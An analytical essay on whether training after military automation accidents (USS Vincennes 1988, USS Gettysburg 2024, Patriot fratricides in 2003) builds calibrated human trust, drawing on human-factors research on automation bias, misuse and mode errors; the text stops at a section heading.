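# Training and Familiarity After Military Automation Accidents, and Whether They Build Appropriate Trust

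## Trust, reliance and familiarity: what training is meant to change

Automation is technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Armed forces use it to steer ships, fly aircraft, identify radar contacts and launch missiles, nearly always with people supervising. Those people sometimes act on wrong outputs or reject correct ones. When an accident follows, the service that owns the system typically holds an inquiry, the inquiry finds that the crew had too little training (usually among other things), and the service introduces a new course.

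The accidents differ widely. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024. Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003. The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker after confusion over a touchscreen steering system. A US Air Force F-35 crashed on landing in 2020, and the New Zealand survey ship HMNZS Manawanui ran aground with its autopilot on.

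Training is rarely the only possible remedy. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center reviewed 37 accidents that involved people working with automation, and drew lessons for design, procedures and management as well as training. But a course is usually quicker and cheaper than a new control panel, and governments have also written training into policy. Under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less likely to over-rely on it (quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of West Point cadets by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

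Attendance figures and exam passes cannot show whether such a course changes how people rely on the machine. The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) gives some reason to doubt that it does, since it concluded that training and instructions do not prevent over-reliance on imperfect decision aids.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the research starts from a definition in *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve that person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can count how often an officer accepts a computer's identification of a radar contact, but has to ask about the officer's trust in the computer or infer it.

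Operators can trust automation without relying on it. In the framework Lee and See adopt, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only if circumstances allow. A helmsman may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Operators who are confident in their own skill but doubt the automation tend to choose manual control, while those with the opposite views tend to choose automatic control. A course that improved only manual ship-handling could therefore reduce reliance on the autopilot without changing trust in it, and a trust questionnaire would not detect the change.

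Calibrated, or appropriate, trust matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below it. Suppose a navigation aid is right 95% of the time in open sea and 60% of the time close to shore. A sailor who gives it the same middling trust everywhere may be about right on average, but trusts it too little in open sea and too much close to shore. Lee and See therefore want trust to have the correct overall level, to change when the system's capability changes, and to be specific to the function or mode in use.

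### Two ways of getting it wrong

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as neglect or underuse of it, for which false alarms are a common cause. They also defined "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without regard to how people will then perform, a problem that operator training will not fix.

| | Crew follows the advice | Crew rejects the advice |
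|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Disuse |
| **Advice is wrong** | Misuse | Appropriate rejection |

"Advice" has to include silence here, because an officer of the watch may reasonably take a quiet collision alarm as a sign that nothing is near. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two errors, both of which belong in the misuse cell. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert, and a commission error is acting on automated guidance that is wrong.

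An inquiry into a misuse accident naturally looks at the bottom row of the table. Some invented numbers show why that is not enough. A system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Four crews use it:

| Crew | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B: rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 80 |
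| C: follows one answer in four, at random | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| D: can often tell good advice from bad | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Crew B never follows bad advice, and it is the worst of the four. Crews C and D are harder to separate, because they have the same misuse rate of 25%. Anyone who measured only that rate would conclude that a course which turned crew A into crew C had worked as well as one which turned crew A into crew D. Only the second error rate shows that crew C has learned suspicion and nothing else. (The totals treat all errors as equal. For a weapon they aren't: firing on a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through have different costs, and a sensible crew would lean one way or the other accordingly.)

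*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes an experiment in which people viewed about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was there. A computer aid gave its answer first, and was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants erred with probability 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Misuse was therefore the larger problem, and this held at every level of the aid's accuracy.

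In companion studies, participants saw the aid's answer only after giving their own, and later chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine a small reward. Of those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. The two results come from different measures, so they are not directly comparable. Still, it seems that people can over-rely on an aid or reject it depending on when they see its advice, and that timing is more a matter of design than of training.

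Three further terms describe the tendencies behind these errors. Automation bias means giving an automated aid more weight than its accuracy warrants, even against other available information. Complacency means checking an automated function less often than its reliability and the stakes require. Infrequent checking does not prove complacency, because attention is limited and a very reliable machine may need only occasional checks. Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that should have been followed.

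Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that low automation bias does not imply high algorithm aversion, because a person may be well calibrated. They also hold that high automation bias rules out aversion. That is true of any single piece of advice, but a crew can make both errors over a whole watch, as the people looking for soldiers did.

### Supervising a machine

Most of the systems in these accidents put people in a role that engineers call supervisory control, in which the machine acts and the human monitors it and intervenes when needed. With cruise control, for example, the driver sets a speed, the car works the throttle, and the driver watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in listing the human's remaining tasks as monitoring,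 intervening, learning from experience, giving the machine new instructions, and planning. The report warns that people in this role lose track of the situation and that their manual skills decay. Even motivated operators struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, argues that a person whose only job is to approve the machine's actions will end up unable to supervise it at all.

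A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a system, taken while the system is in another. Many cars offer both plain cruise control, which holds a speed, and an adaptive version, which also slows down behind other traffic. A driver who has the plain version on but thinks it is the adaptive one will keep a foot off the brake while closing on a lorry. This driver may trust the adaptive version no more than it deserves, and is mistaken only about which version is on. General warnings about over-reliance would do little to prevent this error, but a clearer display or a habit of checking the mode might help.

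### Three things called familiarity

A crew described as "familiar" with a system may have heard of it, know how it works, or have operated it, and each of these affects trust in a different way.

Hearsay can change trust in a system without any direct experience of it. People respond more slowly to alarms after encountering false ones, but in an experiment cited by Lee and See, a rumour that understated the rate of false alarms eliminated this slowdown. The rumour raised participants' trust by misinforming them. A little familiarity with a technology can also produce overconfidence in it, according to behavioural research summarised by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita.

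Knowing how a system works means knowing what it senses, what rules it applies and where those rules fail. This kind of familiarity lets a person predict a failure that has not happened yet. It also lets people keep using a flawed machine sensibly. Lee and See report that operators will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small unpredictable fault damages trust more than a large constant one.

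Operating a system gives direct evidence of its performance, but only in the conditions the operator happens to meet. Drivers who learn about driver-assistance features only by using them can come to misuse or misunderstand them after a few encounters. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give the example of Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he "got so comfortable" that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. In one comparison, pilots handed more tasks to automation than students did, which the researcher attributed to the pilots' greater familiarity with it. This suggests that the pilots relied on automation more, but it doesn't establish whether their reliance was better matched to what the automation could do.

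### What 300 smooth uses can teach

Operators learn little about rare failures from experience. If a system fails on average once in 1,000 uses, about three in four operators who have used it 300 times will never have seen it fail (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). An operator would need about 3,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

After 300 uses without incident, an operator can more or less rule out a system that fails once in 100 uses, because such a system would produce that record only about 5% of the time. But the operator still has almost no way to tell a system that fails once in 1,000 uses from one that is ten times as reliable. The first would produce the same record about 74% of the time and the second about 97%, which favours the more reliable system by odds of only 1.3 to 1.

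The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that every use carries the same risk. Failures often cluster, however, because automation works well in some conditions and badly in others. If most failures occur in crowded airspace, a crew that has operated only in empty airspace has almost certainly seen none, and may then see several in its first week in busier airspace.

Trust still tends to grow, because people learn about automation mainly by relying on it, and each smooth use adds a little trust. People also check a trusted machine less often, so they can miss faults, and their trust may keep rising despite those faults. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For nearly all of that time, the crew would have experienced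 the system as running smoothly.

A service can learn more about a system's failures than any one of its operators can. A hundred operators with 300 uses each would see about 30 failures between them, but about 74 of the hundred would see none. If the service collects and studies those failures, it can teach its crews what most of them could not have learned on the job.

### Procedures and judgement

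Much depends on what the course teaches. Hawley and colleagues use the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's scheme, which divides human work into skill-based behaviour (smooth and automatic, such as typing a command), rule-based behaviour (applying a stored rule to a recognised situation) and knowledge-based behaviour (working out what to do when no rule fits). Training in procedures builds the skills and rules, such as which switch to use, in what order and on whose authority. Training in judgement prepares people for cases that no rule covers, including when an operator must decide whether to believe the display.

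Under supervisory control, the machine takes over most of the skill-based work and much of the rule-based work, while the hard decisions stay with the human. A course that teaches only procedures would therefore prepare crews for a shrinking share of their job. It could still help, since drilling crews to call out the current mode may well prevent mode errors. To train judgement, Lee and See suggest teaching operators how reliable the automation is, how it works, what its designers built it for, and how the situation changes what it can do. They offered this as tentative guidance from their model and did not claim to have tested such a course.

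Judgement about when to rely on a machine is harder to test than procedure, which an instructor can mark against a checklist. To test judgement, the instructor needs scenarios in which the machine is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with no outward sign of which, and must count how often the crew trusts it when it is wrong and rejects it when it is right. If the machine fails in every scenario, a crew that always distrusts it gets full marks.

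## The Aegis air-defence system: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The American cruisers USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg both carried the Aegis air-defence system, and each shot down an aircraft that was no threat to it. On the Vincennes, Aegis had correct data about the aircraft's height, but the crew misreported it. On the Gettysburg, the identification equipment was faulty, but the sailors on watch believed that it worked. Broadly, the Vincennes crew relied on the machine too little and the Gettysburg crew too much, though both descriptions need some qualification.

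### What Aegis does and what its crew decides

Aegis connects a warship's radar to its computers and missiles. It searches for aircraft and missiles, follows each one as a "track", and guides the ship's own missiles to any track the ship engages. The crew runs it from the combat information centre, a room of consoles and large screens.

Sailors identify a track by its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to IFF ("identification friend or foe"). An IFF set sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. The correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, or the ship's own set may be failing to receive or display the reply.

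The crew can hand parts of this work to the computer by switching on "doctrines", which are sets of rules. Kahn and colleagues describe arrangements that run from manual identification to automatic firing:

| Setting | What Aegis does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and follows the track | Decides whether it is friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Identification doctrines | Sends IFF queries, assigns identities, removes clutter from the display | Switches the rules on, and can still identify tracks by hand |
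| Auto SM | Picks out threatening tracks | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

Several qualified sailors normally help identify a single track. The Navy has preferred to leave such decisions to them, whereas the Army told the crews of its similar Patriot system to fight in automatic mode by default. In both Aegis accidents, the captain decided to fire.

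### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, late in the Iran-Iraq war, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Its crew also had reason to expect an air attack, because an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, then took off and climbed towards the cruiser from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used.

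Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but sailors in the combat information centre reported that it was military and that it was descending, as an attacker might. About seven minutes after the aircraft took off, the Vincennes fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian, but this simplifies the information the crew had about its identity. Although the airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code, a sailor also read a military code, which the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Investigators in the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought this code had probably come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The sailor had set the IFF query to the area around the airfield and had not moved it as the airliner flew away. This looks more like a mode error than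 distrust, since reading a code off the display is a good way to identify an aircraft as long as the query is following it.

The altitude error is a better example of too little reliance, but it is also ambiguous. Kahn and colleagues say only that the crew did not seem to recognise the correct information. A sailor who reads "climbing" and refuses to believe it distrusts the machine, which might be algorithm aversion. A sailor who misreads a number, or repeats a shipmate's mistake without looking, may trust Aegis completely. An observer would count both as under-reliance because both fail to act on correct data. But training crews to trust the computer more would help only the sailor who disbelieved it.

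The displays made altitude easy to misread. The large screens that the captain watched did not show it. A sailor had to read it as a number on a small console screen and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty's inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and it attributed the errors largely to stress and to the crew interpreting the data to fit the attack they expected. It also recommended that the Navy study how stress affects the crews of such ships. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the inquiry but wanted the screens improved, including the way they showed altitude.

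People who blame the displays seem to have a strong case about altitude. If a system holds the right number but displays it in a way that frightened people misread, then "the system worked" means only that the number was right. But the displays are harder to accept as a complete explanation. A clearer altitude figure would not have corrected the military code, and somebody still had to check the figure while the ship was in a gun battle.

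### Ten years of research on decisions under stress

The Navy then spent more than a decade researching how crews make such decisions. The best-known programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), developed training methods for teams in combat information centres. Three of these methods are relevant to what happened aboard the Vincennes.

Stress exposure training begins by explaining what stress does to attention and judgement. Trainees then practise the relevant skills in calm conditions, and instructors gradually add time pressure, noise or conflicting information. In team self-correction, the team reviews its own exercise afterwards. An instructor steers the discussion towards topics such as who passed which information to whom and who noticed a mistake, but leaves the team to work out what went wrong. Scenario-based training builds the exercise around planned events. Instructors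 decide beforehand what a good response to each event is and record whether the team gives it. They might have one sailor misreport an airliner's altitude and see whether anyone else checks a console and speaks up.

In a US Army report, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) summarise what the Navy concluded from its research after the Vincennes incident. The Navy concluded that good decisions depend mainly on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what it will do next. Situation awareness requires deep technical and tactical expertise, so better equipment cannot provide it to operators of marginal skill. The Navy also concluded that Aegis training had to teach people to adapt to situations that did not fit the routine drills, and that training aboard ship had to develop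 teams as well as individuals.

These conclusions concern how well people and teams perform, not whether sailors' trust in Aegis matched its reliability. Better teamwork scores would not settle that question, because a team could score well on passing information promptly even if the information was wrong. On the Vincennes, the mistaken report that the airliner was descending reached the captain without difficulty.

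Still, the methods could improve reliance indirectly. A sailor who habitually checks a shipmate's report against the console will use correct data more often, whatever the sailor thinks of the machine in general. This habit of checking and correcting one another appears in the Gettysburg investigation as "forceful backup".

### Two missiles in the Red Sea

On 14 December 2024, the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group entered the Red Sea to fight Houthi forces in Yemen. The Gettysburg, which commanded the group's air and missile defence, arrived four days later. Early on 22 December local time (late on 21 December GMT), it fired on two of the carrier's own jets.

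The Navy released a redacted investigation a year later, together with three others from the same deployment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little integrated training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. The investigators' account, which several news organisations have quoted at length, contains much more about the equipment.

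According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier launched its first strikes on the Houthis at around 5 p.m. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down at about six and came back just after nine. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. Later that night, observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed.

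Several aircraft were in fact still flying. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's reconstruction from the redacted report, the Gettysburg detected two tracks at 11.23 p.m. and fired the first missile a minute or two later. The target was an F/A-18F Super Hornet at about 2,000 feet, which had already checked in with the carrier to land. Its two crew members watched the missile turn towards them and ejected. Both survived. About forty seconds after the first launch, the cruiser fired at another Super Hornet five nautical miles behind. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the aircraft.

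The cruiser had mistaken both jets for anti-ship missiles. It also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but almost five minutes passed before the strike group's watch officer gave the order to cease fire.

### A fault that the watch did not know about

The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks. Shukla reports that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven faults a day in the final week, in the encrypted mode that American military aircraft use. In the five hours before the shootdown, the equipment failed and the crew reset it five times. Nobody reported this to the strike group, whose standing orders required every American ship to have fully working IFF. Investigators quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said that the display sometimes showed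 old replies, sometimes left out the encrypted ones, and sometimes failed to match replies to the radar tracks that ships and aircraft were sharing.

A new watch took over in the combat information centre while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that these sailors did not know about the IFF malfunction, and that the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

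An example with invented numbers shows how much this mattered. Suppose that four in five contacts approaching the carrier are friendly, the fifth is hostile, and hostile contacts never give a friendly reply. If a working IFF set misses 2% of friendly contacts, the probability that a contact giving no reply is hostile is about 93% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02)). If a faulty set misses half of them, the probability is only 33% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)). The screen looks the same in both cases, so a sailor who did not know about the fault would be nearly sure that a friendly jet that gave no reply was hostile, even if he reasoned perfectly from what he saw.

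Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) summarises the finding as over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That fairly describes what the crew did, but it may not describe their trust, because they may have trusted IFF about as much as a working set deserved and been wrong only about its condition that night. Multiple watchstanders told investigators that the Gettysburg often had IFF problems, so the fault was well known aboard, but the sailors who needed to know that it was present at 11.23 p.m. did not. Operators can work around a fault they know about, but here the incoming watch needed the outgoing watch to tell them about it.

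The crew also bear some responsibility, because they had evidence besides IFF. According to the investigators, "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. At 11.25 p.m. the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. The investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team had failed to help him regain it.

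The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter was landing, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The investigators thought that physiological and psychological factors might have weakened the watch team's understanding of events. They did not think these problems excused the shot.

### Seven days out of forty-five

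The Gettysburg had spent little time working with the ships and aircraft it was supposed to defend. It operated with the strike group on seven of the 45 days before the accident. Over the first three months of the deployment, it was with the group on 23% of the days when the carrier flew aircraft. An official from the strike group told investigators that he would have liked more than two days of sailing together before deployment, because the ships worked through a list of exercises and had no chance to find out what failed and try something else.

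The effects were visible on the night. Officers from the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the air-defence command attending the briefing for the strike. Shukla reports that the Gettysburg's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the zones in which fighters and ship-launched missiles would both operate. A crew that regularly tracks the same air wing learns what its returning jets look like on the screen and how late the last of them tend to be. A course on Aegis would not provide this familiarity with the people the crew works alongside.

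The division of command made the gap worse. Officers on the carrier controlled the defensive fighters, while those on the Gettysburg controlled the missiles. The group also used "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior forbids it. Shukla argues that this system suits conditions in which everyone can see what is going on, and that the known faults called for tighter control. Because nobody had reported the latest IFF failures, the strike group's staff had no particular reason to tighten it.

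One of the investigators' findings weakens the case for training, which is otherwise an obvious remedy for much of this. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident, but failed to apply forceful backup "as expected, trained on, and certified". The Navy had already taught these sailors to challenge a mistaken decision and had certified that they could do it.

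The investigators also found that watchstanders on the ship and in the wider force were not proficient enough. Both findings can be true if certification tested something easier than the real task. A sailor may readily correct a colleague in an exercise designed to practise corrections, but find it harder to contradict a captain who thinks a missile is about to hit the carrier, particularly if the team has hardly worked together. If certification missed this difficulty, more training of the same kind would produce more certificates but might not make sailors much more likely to challenge a captain's mistake.

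### Fifty-five million dollars and fifteen initiatives

The Navy repaired Aegis and retrained people. Officers who briefed reporters in December 2025 said that the IFF problem was not limited to the Gettysburg or to cruisers. The War Zone quotes them as saying that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and had begun 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation. The Navy also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to apply lessons from accidents to future training, and Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised sending the report to dozens of units and commands.

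None of this shows whether an Aegis crew is now more likely to notice that its IFF has failed, or to stop a captain who is about to fire on a friendly aircraft. The released report leaves out many of the investigators' conclusions, so the Navy may have better evidence than it has published.

Even if misidentifications fell, it would be hard to tell whether the training was responsible, because the Navy changed the software over the same period and a more reliable IFF display would reduce mistakes even if crews thought no differently. The Navy could separate the effects of training and software by putting trained and untrained crews through the same simulated attacks, with the same IFF faults, and recording both the friendly aircraft they shot at and the missiles they let through.

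The count of missiles matters because a service that has just shot down its own jet has strong reasons to become cautious. Shukla writes in his August 2026 commentary that the accident was followed by a sharp reduction in flying, more restrictive procedures for air and missile defence, and a reassessment of equipment. Such procedures may be right for a while, but they could reduce friendly fire simply by making crews slower to shoot at anything.

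### Thirty-six years between the accidents

The two accidents are weak evidence that the Navy learned something from the Vincennes and had forgotten it by 2024, partly because the lessons were different. The Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to the altitude data Aegis had recorded for the aircraft. If the Gettysburg's crew had learned from 1988 to trust the display, they would still have seen two friendly jets shown as unknown contacts.

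A Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, warned that when a contact gives no reply, the IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning. The manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, the crew had to assume that the contact was an enemy. Under that rule, a hurried crew would treat a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set as hostile. The Gettysburg's captain might have defended his shot with the rule if the investigators had not found that there was enough time to avoid shooting.

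A more general lesson would have helped on both ships. Before firing, someone other than the person making the report should check it against an independent source and speak up if the two disagree. TADMUS trained teams in something close to this, and by 2024 the Navy was certifying its watchstanders in forceful backup. Whether or not the later practice came from the earlier one, the idea was still part of Navy training. It failed in use on Gettysburg, on a night when the people involved had little experience of working together.

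Two accidents cannot show how quickly such skills fade. The War Zone describes the Truman group's fighting as among the Navy's fiercest since the Second World War. Earlier crews had seldom faced anything similar, so the long spell without a similar accident is little evidence of whether they would have done better. The recent record also covers much more than the night of the shootdown. By then, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and more than 30 American surface warships have fought in the campaign as a whole. To judge whether Aegis crews had become worse at deciding when to rely on their equipment, the Navy would need to know how often they decided correctly, and accident investigations do not collect that information.

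## The Patriot missile system: two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries engaged 11 targets. They stopped nine ballistic missiles, but the other two targets were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three aircrew died. An Army board of inquiry criticised the crews' training, and researchers at the Army Research Laboratory spent several years trying to get it changed.

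John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, is the main public source on that effort. He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, helped investigate the accidents, proposed much of the remedy, and wrote or co-wrote the accounts of what became of it. Few people knew the system better, but when he reports that the Army's reforms fell short, he is judging them against his own proposals, which the Army had mostly not adopted. The full reports of the official inquiries are classified, so the public knows their criticisms of training largely through the extracts he quotes.

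### Two firing modes

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them as aircraft, ballistic missiles or other threats. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. If the crew does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted or have run out of time, the system can let a ballistic missile through in semi-automatic mode or shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

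*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's users could accept a high risk of mistakes, because they would have fired it only in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where objects are easier to misidentify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

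Ballistic missiles changed this. They arrive too quickly for a person to take part in every step of an engagement, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Analysts disputed how many Scuds they hit, but the Army came home very confident in Patriot. By Hawley's account, it then reduced both the experience of its crews and the training it gave them. He had written a paper in 1992 that warned against this reliance on automatic mode, and he recalls a member of the 2003 investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything. (It stayed unpublished until 2005, so readers cannot easily check how specific the original warning was.)

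### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The rules allowed a battery to shoot at such a missile in self-defence. The crew had under ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. Whether the crew approved the shot or failed to stop it, this was misuse, because they went along with a wrong classification. They could have questioned the classification in those few seconds only if they already suspected that Patriot made this kind of mistake.

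Some units then put their launchers on standby. Patriot could remain in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

The F/A-18 was shot down under this arrangement. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's onboard seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

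The order was a mode error. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the order would have done what the director intended. Hawley writes that the director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot what readying a launcher would do in that mode. The director could have made either mistake without trusting Patriot too much. Commanders had introduced the standby arrangement because they had begun to trust the system less, but the arrangement gave a routine order a new and lethal effect. A general warning that Patriot makes mistakes might have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, but it would not have covered the effect of the tactical director's order.

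The Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. In his view, the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

The two shots made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, a share the Army considered unacceptable. But that figure is an unreliable measure of how often Patriot goes wrong. With so few engagements, the result is compatible with an underlying rate from about 2% to about 52% (a 95% confidence interval). The figure also excludes friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked but did not shoot at. Letting Patriot fire was right in the other nine engagements, so crews who had learned only to distrust it might have spared both aircraft but let nine missiles through.

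### Trusting the system without question

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about what he called the crews' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

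The team found that the trouble had started long before the war. The Army's operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach operator training or procedures. Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. According to Hawley, the organisation's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The crews therefore trusted Patriot more than its performance justified, although their trust was reasonable given what the Army had told them. Similarly, the sailors on the Gettysburg were unaware of a fault that the previous watch knew about.

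The Army board criticised Patriot training for favouring "rote drills" over "high-level judgment". Drills suit jobs with steps in a fixed order, such as setting up a launcher, but the board objected that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle in much the same way. It concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

Hawley and Mares identify that standard as Table VIII, the entry-level certificate for Patriot crews. The "tables" are groups of tasks of increasing difficulty. One battalion required soldiers to pass Tables I to IV within 90 days of arriving, Tables V to VIII within 180 days and Tables IX to XII within 270 days, and to fight a more intense simulated air battle at each stage. Experts the laboratory interviewed called a Table VIII certificate a "learners permit". It meant that a crew could cope when things were what they appeared to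 be, but in both accidents things were not what they appeared to be.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in a separate review. It wanted Patriot to move from full automation towards a system whose operators understood and controlled each engagement. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

### Routine expertise and adaptive expertise

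As a remedy, the laboratory proposed training in two stages. The first, for routine expertise, would teach soldiers and crews to handle standard situations reliably. The second, for adaptive expertise, would teach them to recognise and deal with situations they had never practised. Hawley and Mares thought that existing training resembled the first stage, but with weaker standards and feedback than it needed, and that it largely stopped there.

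Adaptive training would use the Defense Science Board's surprises. An instructor might, for example, insert a track that Patriot labels as an anti-radiation missile but flies like an aircraft, and see whether anyone questions the label. Hawley and Mares warned against just replaying the incidents of 2003, since the next war would produce different ones. A surprise becomes another drill if crews rehearse it often enough. They would learn to spot, say, a false missile track caused by radar interference, but might be no better at spotting anything else.

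For the same reason, Hawley and Mares estimated that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start playing to win. They cited no study for this number, so it is probably best treated as a rule of thumb. After each run, an expert would tell the crew whether each decision was right and why. The explanation matters because a crew can get the right result for a bad reason. For example, they might spare a friendly aircraft only because they were too slow to shoot it.

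Most of this is about skill in general, but *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) deals directly with trust. Hawley and his colleagues wanted the Army to test Patriot enough to know where the automation became unreliable, tell crews honestly what it had found, and then train them in those conditions. Crews would learn to trust Patriot in some situations and check it in others. But they also wrote that it was "not clear" whether even well-prepared operators could make these distinctions, and they asked for much more research.

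They also asked whether soldiers should first learn on a less automated system, but left the question open. In a manual system, a beginner can start with simple tasks and work up to harder ones. Patriot in automatic mode does most of the job from the first day, and its filters can hide the information a learner would use to pick up patterns.

### How firm is the 5,000-hour estimate?

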